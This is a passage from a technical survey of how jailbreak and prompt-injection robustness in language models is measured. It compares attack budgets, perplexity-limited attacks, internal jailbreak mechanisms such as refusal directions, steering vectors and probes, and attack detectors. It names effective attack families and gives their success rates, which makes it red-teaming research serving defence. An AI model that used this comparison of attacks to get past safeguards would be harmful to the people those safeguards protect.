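Kang and colleagues matched the sizes of their image attacks by how well a defence prepared for them coped, while Laidlaw and colleagues matched theirs by how noticeable the changes were to people. They showed people an original and an altered photograph for one second each, with a quarter-second blank in between, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 judgements, covering seven attacks at three sizes each. A "medium" warp and a "medium" colour shift in their tests are therefore about equally noticeable.

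A role-play framing has no such number. A tester can make the story longer, but that does not reliably make the attack stronger. Rando and colleagues mention that researchers could set artificial limits, such as a fixed-length prefix, but have mostly avoided doing so because real attackers don't face them.

What a tester can count is effort, and the simplest measure of effort is the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

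1 − (1 − p)^K

If each independent attempt has a 0.01 probability of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90, although the attack is no better per attempt. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 a hundred times, at a common default setting for randomness. Every request succeeded at least once by the refusal-phrase count, and half did according to the grading model. Some responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request, so the first figure is certainly too high, but even the second is high for a test with no jailbreak.

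Matching the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In the same study, one attack wraps the request in nested fiction and originally had one response per request, while another repeatedly rephrases the request and could generate up to 25 responses. On Vicuna, the rephrasing attack was 32 percentage points ahead. When the researchers allowed both attacks at most five responses, it was 50 points behind. They also cut the rephrasing attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Each figure is based on only 50 requests, but chance is unlikely to explain a swing of 82 points.

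Two attacks that use the same number of responses can also take different amounts of effort, because one may need a second language model or long calculations to produce each prompt. *SoK* (2026) therefore counts the time an attack takes and the tokens it uses, including those of any helper models. Boreiko and colleagues count arithmetic operations. They point out that a jailbreak copied from a website scores zero on this measure, however much work went into inventing it.

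Even for a single attack, the effect of more attempts is hard to predict. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) tested mid-sized open models with up to about 10,000 attempts and found that success did not follow a fixed power law, contrary to most earlier work. A tester who knows the success rate at 100 attempts therefore has no standard formula for predicting the rate at 10,000.

Matching attack budgets is still useful, because otherwise the comparison mostly reflects who tried harder. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is better rest on comparisons of unlike things. But matching budgets equalizes only the attackers' effort, and two attacks with the same budget can still differ greatly in how closely they resemble the attacks used in development.

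### One distance for several attacks

Pixel distances are a poor measure of warping. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change most of its pixel values, although a person would hardly notice. A developer who wanted L-infinity training to include such images would have to allow very large distortions, and Laidlaw and colleagues expect a classifier trained that way to perform poorly.

They used a distance called LPIPS instead, which compares how a neural network responds to two images. The network processes both images, and the calculation collects its internal activity at every layer, scaled so that no layer dominates. If φ(x) stands for this long list of numbers, the distance is

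d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

which is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists. Across the attacks in the viewing experiment, it had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference. Attacks that were about equally noticeable also had similar LPIPS distances, while their pixel distances varied widely.

Perceptual adversarial training uses this distance as its limit. At each step, the developer searches for the most damaging image within a distance ε of the original and trains the classifier to label it correctly:

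minimise the average over (x, y) of max loss(f(x′), y), where d(x′, x) ≤ ε

Here f is the classifier, x the original image, y its label and x′ the altered image. The resulting classifier had accuracies of 45.0%, 37.7%, 53.0%, 51.3% and 45.1% against the five attacks in the table above, none of which it had trained on. It withstood all five on 32.5% of the images, compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L-infinity training. Its accuracy on clean images was 72.6%, slightly below the L2 classifier's 75.3%.

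This is strong evidence that one distance can cover several image attacks, but the protection is partial. The researchers' strongest attack within the perceptual limit reduced the same classifier's accuracy to 2.4%. Attacks that are easy to see, such as the sticker, fall outside the limit.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked when training against one attack limits the damage from another. They treat a threat model as a rule N that gives, for each input x, the set N(x) of inputs the attacker may submit in its place, which always includes x. The developer trains on the source threat model S, and the attacker uses the target threat model T. T is unforeseen if it includes everything in S and more. For a model f, L_S(f) and L_T(f) are the average losses when the attacker picks the worst input allowed under S and T, respectively.

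They divide the classifier f into a part h, which turns an input into a list of numbers called features, and a part g, which turns the features into a label. Feature variation is the largest distance between the features of any two inputs that the attacker may submit, averaged over the data:

V(h, N) = average over x of max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂, with x₁ and x₂ in N(x)

The central result is then

L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

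where σ limits how fast the output of g can change as the features change, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the output. The argument is short. Since S includes the unaltered input, the loss under S is at least the loss on that input. On average, the worst input in T has features no further than V(h, T) from those of the unaltered input. Its output can therefore differ by at most σ times that distance, and its loss by at most ρ times as much again.

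A developer who doesn't know T can't calculate V(h, T). Dai and colleagues therefore need a further link, an expansion function s for which

V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S))

for every h that the developer might train. The function must increase with its input and shrink to zero as the input does. If it exists, the developer can lower the bound for an unknown attack by making the features steadier under the known one.

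Dai and colleagues prove that such a bound exists for a class of linear feature extractors and attacks from the L1, L2 and L-infinity family. For neural networks they have only measurements. Across 315 saved versions of their models for each source attack, with L2 and L-infinity each used as source and target, a straight line with a fairly small slope worked as an upper bound. They warn that the bounds can be loose and may predict the real loss poorly. Still, adding a training penalty based on the idea to a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on L2 raised accuracy from 0.8% to 34.4% when the attacker could choose L2 or StAdv, while clean accuracy fell from 88.5% to 85.2%.

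The inequality needs a limited set T(x), but text doesn't provide a limit. If the attacker may submit any prompt, T(x) is the set of all prompts for every x, and V(h, T) is the largest distance between the features of any two prompts. A developer could make this distance small only by building an assistant that treats a question about soup and a question about explosives almost identically. The inequality would still be true, but no useful assistant could have a low bound.

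A tester could instead define T(x) as all role-play framings of one seed prompt. That set makes sense, but nobody can list its members or search it reliably. V is defined as a maximum, so measuring it on a sample of framings gives too low a figure. There is also no expansion function connecting one type of attack to another, so the theory does not rule out an assistant whose features are steady under role-play but vary greatly under coded text. Researchers have to test by experiment whether different jailbreaks have similar effects inside a model.

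For text, the closest equivalent to distortion size is in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model converts tokens (pieces of text) into before processing them. These numbers can change by small amounts, so a developer can train a model against the worst change within a radius ε. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) derives a bound linking the training radius to robustness against real jailbreak prompts, and the bound improves as the radius grows. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) found that trained models were more robust to changes within the radius, but that embedding attacks with no size limit broke all of them.

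This is a real distance, and it probably helps with training, but it is much weaker than LPIPS for comparing attack types. A role-play framing adds whole sentences instead of slightly shifting the words already there. Most points within the radius also don't correspond to any text that someone could type.

### Gradient search and weak attacks

A pixel value can change from 120 to 121, and researchers can use the network's gradients to find which small changes would do the most damage. According to Rando and colleagues, automated attacks on image classifiers consistently found worst-case inputs and outperformed people. This slightly overstates how reliable the attacks were, since the basic search had made DINOv2 look more robust than it was. But researchers had a stronger search that they could run on every model.

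One word can't be changed gradually into another. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) explains that attackers can't apply gradient methods to text directly, because converting text into tokens is not differentiable. The attacker's goal is also less clear, because "harmful" has no formula. Attackers therefore often optimise a substitute, such as the probability that the response begins by agreeing to help.

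A low success rate on text may therefore mean either that the model is strong or that the attack is weak. Carlini and colleagues designed a test to distinguish the two. They used brute force to find short inputs that made the small model GPT-2 produce a particular continuation with a probability of about one in a million. Then they ran two published text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on the same problems. Every problem had a known solution, so every failure was due to the attack. ARCA solved 11.1% of the problems and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%.

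In the same paper, text attacks on Vicuna, which had been trained to prevent toxic output, succeeded at most 8% of the time. The image attack on Mini GPT-4, an assistant that feeds images into Vicuna, succeeded every time. The two tasks were not identical, but Vicuna had not learned to resist hostile inputs in general. A tester with only the text attacks would have reported a success rate of at most 8% and might have called the model robust.

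Text attacks have improved a great deal since 2023, though gradients don't seem to be the main reason. Boreiko and colleagues ran several attacks on ten open models. GCG, which uses gradients to choose which tokens to replace, succeeded on 28% of requests on average. PRS, which replaces tokens at random and keeps the changes that help, succeeded on 89%. PRS also places the request inside a handwritten template, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search. Still, a developer could easily have assumed that GCG was the stronger test because it uses gradients. Testing Llama3-8b with GCG alone would have given a success rate of 9%, while PRS reached 95%.

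Rando and colleagues note that the best attacks now often come from human experts, who use methods such as persuasion or long conversations that are hard to automate. This makes testing harder, because a developer can't have a human expert attack every candidate model the way an image researcher can run a gradient search on each one.

Work on prompt injection shows the same gap between weak and strong attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack against each of several defences. On Qwen3-4B, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average and the adaptive ones 41.8%. Some of the difference may come from the test cases, since the adaptive attacks ran on 40 cases from a vulnerable subset and the fixed attacks on 420. In *AutoDojo* (2026),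 a detector called PIGuard cut the success of a fixed attack to 0.0% on every model, a kind of result the paper calls "cheaply earned". The paper's adaptive attack had some success against most of the defences that had stopped the fixed one. In a few cases, mainly against weak defences, it did worse than the fixed attack, so a tester should run both and report the higher figure.

If an assistant fails on only 5% of prompts from a withheld attack type, it may have learned something general about harmful requests. The prompts may also have been clumsy, or the judge may have missed violations. An easy check is to run the same prompts on a model with weak safeguards. If they rarely work there either, the low failure rate is mostly due to the prompts.

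### A strong defence to compare with

The image score UAR divides a model's accuracy under an attack by the accuracy of classifiers trained on that attack. Even for images, a model can exceed this reference without training on the attack. On CIFAR-10, a classifier that Laidlaw and colleagues trained directly on StAdv had 53.9% accuracy against it, while one of their perceptually trained classifiers reached 64.5% without training on StAdv.

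Scores for text usually start from the opposite end. *SoK* defines the defence success rate as the relative reduction in attack success:

(α − α_d) / α

where α is the attack success rate on the undefended model and α_d the rate with the defence. A defence that reduces one attack from 80% to 8% and another from 10% to 1% scores 90% on both. This corrects for attacks that hardly work to begin with. But UAR compares a defence with what preparation could have achieved, and this score compares it with doing nothing. A developer who gets 90% can't tell whether training on the attack would have given 91% or 99.9%.

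A copy of the assistant trained on the withheld attack type could serve as the reference, but only if testers set a maximum over-refusal rate for it. An image classifier has to name the right object in every attacked image, so it can't gain accuracy by declining to answer. But an assistant trained on role-play attacks can bring their success rate close to zero by refusing all role-play. The reference score would then be almost perfect for any attack type that is easy to recognise, and dividing by it would change very little. Testers would also have to measure the reference model's usefulness over an open-ended range of tasks, which Rando and colleagues consider a hard problem in itself.

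The copy might also be less well prepared than it seems. In image training, the search produces new worst-case images for the current classifier at every step. Text training instead relies on examples the developer can generate, and *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* found that it remains brittle when those examples cover too few strategies. A model trained on 1,000 role-play prompts may have learned to resist only some kinds of role-play.

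Some defences for images are certified, meaning they come with a proof that no change within a given limit can alter the label. Such a proof requires a limit on the attack. Unrestricted prompts have no such limit, so Rando and colleagues see little hope of building defences against them on similar foundations.

### Limiting attacks to plausible text

Rando and colleagues conclude that researchers who want scientific progress should work on narrow problems with exact definitions, as image researchers did with pixel limits. Boreiko and colleagues probably offer the best such problem for jailbreaks. They require the prompt to look like text that people write, but don't limit its distance from a seed prompt.

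Their measure uses a bigram model, which is a table of how often each token follows each other token in a collection of about a trillion tokens. The probability of a token w₂ after a token w₁ is the number of times the pair occurs divided by the number of times w₁ occurs, with one added to each count so that unseen pairs don't get a probability of zero. Eight tokens in a row contain seven pairs, and their perplexity is

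(1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7)

where P₁ to P₇ are the probabilities of the seven pairs. If every pair had a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity would be 100. An attack is within the threat model if every run of eight tokens in the prompt has a perplexity below 38,276. The researchers chose this threshold so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass. The attacker has one turn of conversation, can't change the system prompt and may use the model's parameters. The researchers also record the computing that each attack needs.

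They tested five attacks with 300 harmful requests. The table gives average percentage success rates over ten models with no limit, with the limit applied to the same prompts, and with the attack redesigned to stay within the limit.

| Attack | No limit | Same prompts, with limit | Redesigned for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS, random token changes | 89 | 0 | 82 |
| GCG, gradient-guided token changes | 28 | about 1 | 24 |
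| AutoDAN, evolving text placed before the request | 22 | 16 | 19 |
| PAIR, rewriting by another language model | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| BEAST, likely words added after the request | 10 | 9 | 10 |

The last column shows that a simple filter had not solved the problem of nonsense prompts, though the middle column alone would suggest that it almost had. On Llama2-7b, the redesigned PRS reduced the perplexity of its added text from about 12 million to 36,045, just under the limit. Earlier attacks adapted to a perplexity filter were evidently too weak. According to Boreiko and colleagues, their reported success rates were low even against Vicuna-7B, which has poor safeguards.

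The threshold works rather like a distortion size. When the researchers tightened it so that 95% of ordinary text would pass, PRS's success rate on Llama2-7b was about 25% at most, compared with 62% at the original threshold on the same 50 requests. The threshold also means the same thing for every model, because the bigram table doesn't depend on the model under test. This partly restores the second assumption, at least for attacks that work by adding strange text.

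The filter works less well outside English. The researchers translated the plain harmful requests, with no attack applied, and the filter rejected 68.7% of them in Finnish, 29.0% in German, and none in Chinese or Korean, compared with 0.3% in English. In a real product, it would probably block a lot of ordinary Finnish text.

The bigger gap is in fluent attacks. The perplexity limit lowered PAIR's success rate only from 14% to 13%, because PAIR already writes normal sentences. The fluent attacks in this experiment were fairly weak, but in tests by Nguyen and colleagues, prompts that used ordinary persuasion had the highest average success rate of eight attacks, 52.7%, when the grading model was the judge. The exact figure is doubtful because the attacker had five attempts per request and nobody had validated that judge against human labels. A perplexity limit would still hardly affect such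 prompts. Role-play and persuasion also still have no size that a tester could increase or match to another attack.

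## Whether different jailbreaks work the same way inside a model

Even without a measure of distance between prompts, researchers can compare what different jailbreaks do inside a model. If a role-play story and a string of nonsense characters work by changing the same internal features, a model that withstands one may well withstand the other, and a developer who tests a few attack types would learn something about the rest. If each type works differently, the developer learns little about a type without testing it.

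A language model represents each token of a prompt, at each layer, as a list of numbers called activations. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token at each one. Some concepts seem to correspond to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the list. Researchers disagree about whether all successful jailbreaks shift the activations in much the same direction.

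### Predicting success on a withheld type

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, examined this by withholding attack types. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and ran the prompts on five open models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. Those combinations give 10,500 prompts, but the dataset has 10,800, so it probably also includes the 300 requests with no attack applied. They used the HarmBench judge to classify which responses were harmful.

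They then trained probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts something about the prompt or the response. These probes predicted whether a jailbreak would succeed, using only the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. (A detector built for use normally has to flag failed attacks as well.) The simplest probe calculates

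p = sigmoid(w · x + w₀)

where x is the list of activations, averaged over the layers, and w is a list of weights that the probe learns. The constant w₀ shifts the total, and the sigmoid function turns it into a probability between 0 and 1. Two other designs were small neural networks, which can pick up patterns that a weighted sum misses.

For the test on known attack types, the researchers balanced the data so that half the prompts were successful jailbreaks and guessing would be right 50% of the time. They trained on 80% of the prompts and tested on the rest, and both sets included every attack type. Accuracy was over 80% for Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-8B, and at least 70% for Gemma-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

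They next made ten datasets from the ten most successful methods, each leaving out a different method. Mean accuracy on the withheld method was typically under 70%. Individual probes often did worse than guessing, and only a small portion exceeded 80%. The neural network probes had the same difficulty as the simple one. When a probe does worse than guessing, the pattern that went with success in the other nine methods tends to go with failure in the tenth.

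Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features. That is reasonable, but part of the drop on new attack types may come from an inflated score on known types. A random split puts the same attack methods in the training and test data, so the probe could have learned to recognise the methods. On Llama-3.1-8B, the median method succeeded on 4% of requests and the best on 40%, so a probe that only recognised the best few methods would often be right about whether an attack succeeded.

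The probes also had few successful jailbreaks to train on. On Llama-3.2-3B, the best method worked on 14% of requests, or about 42 of the 300. The ten best methods together therefore produced at most about 420 successes to train a probe with 3,072 weights. A feature common to all ten methods could be hard to find with so little data. The researchers say that universal features may exist that their probes failed to capture.

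Ministral-8B was the exception, with consistently higher accuracy on withheld methods for every kind of probe. Kirch and colleagues describe it as a model without explicit safety training, so its failures may be more alike. But the median method succeeded on 26% of requests and the best on over 90%, so its probes also had far more successful jailbreaks to learn from. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

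To check whether the probes had found patterns that affect the models' behaviour, the researchers altered the activations while the models answered 100 plain harmful requests. Using a neural network probe to push the activations towards jailbreak success nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers. Pushing them the other way reduced harmful answers more than a round of safety training on the same data did. The patterns therefore influence whether a model complies, even though they were poor predictors of success for a new jailbreak method.

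The most successful method also differed between models. Asking for an encyclopedia article worked best on Gemma-7B, a fictional developer mode on Llama-3.1-8B, and a persona on Ministral-8B. Telling the model how to begin its answer worked best on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B. A developer who chooses test attacks that worked best on another model could easily leave out the one that works best on their own.

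### The refusal feature

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) is the starting point for the case that different jailbreaks share a mechanism. It identified one direction in each model's activations that largely controls refusal. Removing that direction at every layer and every token made the models answer harmful requests that they would normally refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

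Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, asked whether jailbreaks do something similar. They calculated the direction, which they call the refusal feature, at each layer:

r = (average activations on 500 harmful requests) − (average activations on 500 harmless requests)

They then ran four attacks (GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of handwritten templates) on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. For the prompts that succeeded, they measured how far each attack had moved the activations from those on the plain request. All four attacks moved the activations partly in the direction opposite to r, much more so than chance would explain.

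In a further experiment they put the refusal feature back. If r̂ is the refusal feature scaled to length 1 and h is the activations on a jailbreak prompt, the new activations are

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂ + m r̂

Here r̂ · h measures how strongly the feature is present, and m is its average strength on the plain harmful requests. The formula leaves everything else about the prompt unchanged. With the feature restored, all four attacks almost stopped working.

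This is weaker evidence of one general mechanism than Yu and colleagues take it to be, because adding the same direction makes models refuse even harmless requests. Restoring it would probably cause a refusal however the attack had worked. The measured shifts have a similar problem, since they come only from successful attacks. A prompt that the model is about to answer should look more like other prompts it answers, however the attack worked.

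The researchers also used the refusal feature for training, which gives developers more useful evidence. They trained each model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests and removed the feature from its activations some of the time, so that the model had to learn to refuse without relying on it. They recalculated the feature every four training steps because training changes the activations. The fair comparison is with ordinary refusal training, which used the same data but left the feature in place. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over three judges.

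| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Handwritten templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 7.1 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 |
| Refusal feature removed | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 |
| Refusal feature removed | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 |
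| Gemma-7B, original | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 54.7 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 9.9 |
| Refusal feature removed | 11.6 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 9.9 |

Removing the feature in training gave a lower rate than ordinary refusal training in 11 of the 12 comparisons and the same rate in the other. It caused little over-refusal. The largest change was on Mistral-7B, which answered 88.4% of harmless but risky-sounding requests after training, down from 92.4% before.

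The training data contained harmful requests rather than prompts made with the four attacks, so one change in training protected against several attack types at once. The attacks were not fully held out, though, because the researchers had already studied them when they designed the method. The protection also does not prove that the refusal feature is the mechanism, because an existing method that trains against whatever change to the activations makes harmful answers most likely cut GCG's success rate to 9.1% on Llama-3-8B, although it did worse than the new method against PAIR.

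Some GCG prompts still broke the trained Llama model. Yu and colleagues noticed that these prompts often led it to answer in Italian or very colloquial English, both far from the harmless instructions they had used to calculate the feature. A protection based on an average over ordinary English prompts may therefore be weakest against attacks that change the language.

### Steering with another attack's vector

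Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested more directly whether one jailbreak type can substitute for another. For each type, they took 282 harmful requests and subtracted the model's activations on each plain request from its activations on the jailbreak version. They averaged these differences to get that type's jailbreak vector. They then took 20 already successful jailbreak prompts of a different type and steered the model by subtracting the vector from its activations at every token as it answered.

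Steering stopped many of the jailbreaks on all four of the models that were easy to break, and a random vector of the same length did much less, which suggests that the two types have something in common. On Qwen1.5-14B the vectors consistently made the model refuse again. Even the vector made from GCG's nonsense strings worked against jailbreaks written in ordinary sentences. A vector made from requests for encyclopedia articles was somewhat less effective.

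The jailbreak vectors were fairly similar, with average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66 across the four models (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated). Two control vectors, one for happiness and one for translating the request into Italian, were much less similar to the rest. The translation did not work as a jailbreak, which suggests that the jailbreak vectors share something connected with success, but this could again be just the difference between complying and refusing.

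In three of the four models, the jailbreak vectors also pointed partly away from a harmfulness vector, made by contrasting harmful questions with harmless ones. Jailbreaks might therefore work by making requests seem harmless to the model. But when Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness part from the jailbreak vectors, the vectors became only slightly less similar to one another. The researchers also found no clear relationship between how much a jailbreak reduced the harmfulness signal and how often it succeeded. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* may explain why. It finds that harmfulness and refusal have different directions inside the model, and that some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

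The steering results cover a limited range of attacks. Ball and colleagues left out two common ciphers and all multi-turn attacks, which include some of the types most likely to work differently. On the three better-protected Llama models, they could test only two or three types of attack. Defences built on steering also seem to generalise less well than these experiments suggest. According to *Steering Beyond the Support*, existing steering defences depend on a fixed set of training attacks and fail on unseen ones.

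### Moving an attack to another model

An attack found on one model often works on others, but this transfer between models doesn't show that different jailbreaks share a mechanism. If the same role-play prompt breaks models A and B, the two models have a weakness in common. A developer who then trains model A to resist role-play still doesn't know whether it will also resist coded text.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) studied how 33 attacks transfer between 20 open models. An attack was more likely to transfer when it worked more strongly on the first model, and when the two models' activations on harmless prompts were more similar.

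The researchers then increased the similarity on purpose by training one model, the student, on another model's answers to harmless instructions. They also trained the student on its own refusals so that it would keep its safeguards. In one pair the similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that worked on the student became more likely to work on the other model, although the student had never seen that model respond to a harmful request. The increase in transfer did not exactly match the increase in similarity, perhaps because the researchers measured similarity at only one layer.

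This means that attacks which broke a similar model are good candidates for a developer to test. In the same study, persona-style jailbreaks transferred between models far more often than ciphers did. The study attributes this to natural-language attacks exploiting something that models have in common, while ciphers depend on quirks of a particular model. If so, how well a model resists personas is probably a poor predictor of how well it resists ciphers.

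### How far the findings conflict

The steering results and the results on withheld types can both be right, because the experiments made different comparisons. Ball and colleagues compared jailbreak prompts with plain requests in their steering experiments, while the probes that Kirch and colleagues tested on withheld types had to separate jailbreaks that worked from ones that didn't. A shift that every jailbreak causes, including the failed ones, would make steering carry over between types but would hardly help a probe predict success.

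They do conflict with the stronger claim that jailbreaks succeed simply by lowering one refusal signal. If that were true, a probe trained on nine methods should have detected the signal in the tenth. The claim might still be true if many of the failed jailbreaks did not end in refusals. The HarmBench judge also counts vague or incoherent answers as failures, and a small model may comply but misinterpret a strangely written prompt.

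Jailbreaks may act differently in a model's early layers but similarly in later ones, which would reconcile the findings. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) provide some support for this in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*. Using the same collection of jailbreaks as Kirch and colleagues, they looked for the fewest changes that would make a model refuse again. Each change reset the strength of one concept at one token to its value on the plain request. Llama-3.1-8B needed about six changes on average. In early layers, the changes fell mostly on the user's own words, which differ from one jailbreak to the next. In middle layers, they fell more on the fixed tokens that follow every prompt.

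Kumar and Ahuja examined a jailbreak that used a fictional developer mode to ask about illegal firearms. Two changes in a middle layer of the model restored refusal. One strengthened a concept associated with harmful requests, which many jailbreaks might weaken. The other weakened a concept associated with harmless coding questions, which seems particular to this disguise. This is a single example, and the researchers warn that such concepts are hard to interpret.

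Even if two types of attack worked through the same mechanism, a model's resistance to one would not reliably predict its resistance to the other. In the study by Ball and colleagues, GCG succeeded on 85.5% of requests with Vicuna-13B and 12.8% with MPT-7B, while asking for the answer as a poem succeeded on 32.7% with Vicuna-13B and 62.8% with MPT-7B. A developer who tested with only one of these attacks would have chosen a different model as safer depending on which attack they used. This was true even though steering carried over between attack types in both models. GCG's search may have worked badly on MPT-7B.

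It is also unclear how much of this applies to current assistants. The models in the probe, refusal-feature and steering experiments had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and most were released in 2023 or 2024. The jailbreak vectors were most alike in the two largest models that Ball and colleagues compared, which might mean that different jailbreaks work more similarly in larger models, but two models from different families are too few to establish a trend.

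The evidence for a shared mechanism is strongest for attacks in ordinary English and nonsense strings added to English requests. It is weak for ciphers and attacks that change the language. Akhi's detector was also weak against withheld codes and altered spelling. A developer who can withhold only three attack types would probably learn more from a persona, a cipher and a translation than from three kinds of role-play.

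## Attack detectors tested on withheld attack types and datasets

A detector gives each prompt a score, so testers can count its mistakes without judging any answers. They can also easily test one design on several splits of the same data, and the results often differ a lot. For example, the accuracy of Akhi's detector fell from 100% on a random split to 75.5% (standard deviation 3.3 points over three training runs) with three attack types withheld.

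### How shared templates raise a score

Akhi generated the prompts from templates. Most combine one of 12 tasks, such as summarising, with one of 48 short documents and an inserted instruction that is either harmless or an attack. A random split therefore puts near-copies in both the training and test sets. About 70% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

The near-copies make a perfect score easy, but they probably don't account for most of the 25-point drop. The test with withheld types also used new documents and new attack wordings. In a repeat of that test, the detector still caught all 323 attacks of the familiar types and missed only attacks of withheld types.

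The detector's success varied widely across the three withheld types. It caught 18.2% of the attacks that hid their wording in codes or altered spelling, 88.1% of those that split an instruction into pieces, and on average six of the eight in other languages. The overall rate therefore depends on how many prompts of each type the tester happened to write. The detector caught about 45% of all the withheld attacks, which included 300 coded attacks and 180 split ones. It would have caught about 62% if there had been 180 coded attacks and 300 split ones.

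Training on a quarter of the training set gave 76.2% accuracy, and more data of the same kinds did not improve it. But adding 24 examples of coded and split attacks raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test containing only those two attack types and harmless prompts. The gain remained when the test prompts used codes and phrases that were not in the 24 examples.

The extra training on a few examples also made the detector flag most harmless prompts written in code. It correctly passed 92.0% of them before the training and 9.3% afterwards. The training data contained no harmless coded prompts, so the detector had learned to treat code itself as a sign of attack. ProtectAI's detector, which had caught all 300 coded attacks, passed only 12% of the harmless coded prompts, so its perfect result was probably due in large part to flagging anything in code. A test on a withheld attack type needs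 harmless prompts in the same form, because otherwise a detector can score well by flagging everything in that form.

Akhi also tested the detectors on human-written prompts from a public dataset by the company deepset. Akhi's own detector caught 22.2% of the 60 attacks, and ProtectAI's caught 36.7%. Deepset's detector caught 98.3% and passed every harmless prompt, but it had been trained on another part of the same dataset. It had flagged about four-fifths of Akhi's harmless prompts.

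### Withholding a whole dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much detectors depend on familiar datasets. The study combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, including plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract a password, and ordinary questions and emails. The detector was a linear probe that used a model's activations to predict whether a prompt was malicious.

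The main score was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC, or AUROC in some papers). The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of harmless prompts flagged as the threshold changes. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, the tester shuffles the prompts from all the datasets and splits them into five parts. The tester trains the detector on four parts, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. Every dataset therefore appears in both training and testing. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the tester trains on all the datasets but one and tests on that one. Fomin merged two closely related datasets, which left 17 to withhold in turn.

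| Model supplying the activations | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin puts the difference at 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded scores for the smallest model suggest nearly 17. Even Llama's 8.4-point difference means many more errors. Cross-validation suggests that the probe ranks a harmless prompt as more suspicious than an attack in 0.4% of pairs, compared with 8.8% when datasets are withheld.

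Part of the gap may come from pooling scores across datasets to compute the AUC. Each withheld dataset is scored by a differently trained probe, so a score of 0.3 may not mean the same thing in two datasets. Some pooling is unavoidable, because 11 of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, and an AUC requires both. But the gap also appears within single datasets. Among the six that contain both kinds of prompt, the AUC with the dataset withheld ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

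A developer also can't predict from the average how a detector will do on a new dataset, because detection rates varied widely between datasets. The Llama probe caught 90.8% of the requests in AdvBench but 42.8% of those in HarmBench, although both are collections of harmful requests. It caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which places injections in the output of software tools, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of them.

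### Shortcut features

A shortcut feature predicts the right label in the training data for a reason that has little to do with attacks. Six of Fomin's datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so a detector can label their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. Mosscap is an extreme case because every prompt opens with the same instructions to keep a password secret. A probe trained on part of Mosscap was 99.5% accurate on new prompts from it, but accuracy was 79.4% when Mosscap was withheld from training.

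Fomin trained a classifier to identify which dataset each prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. The classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a single concept.

The same features make it possible to look for shortcuts. If w is the weight that the detector gives a feature after training on everything, and w₋ᵢ is its weight when dataset i is missing, the feature's retention is

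r = the smallest value of w₋ᵢ / w over all the datasets

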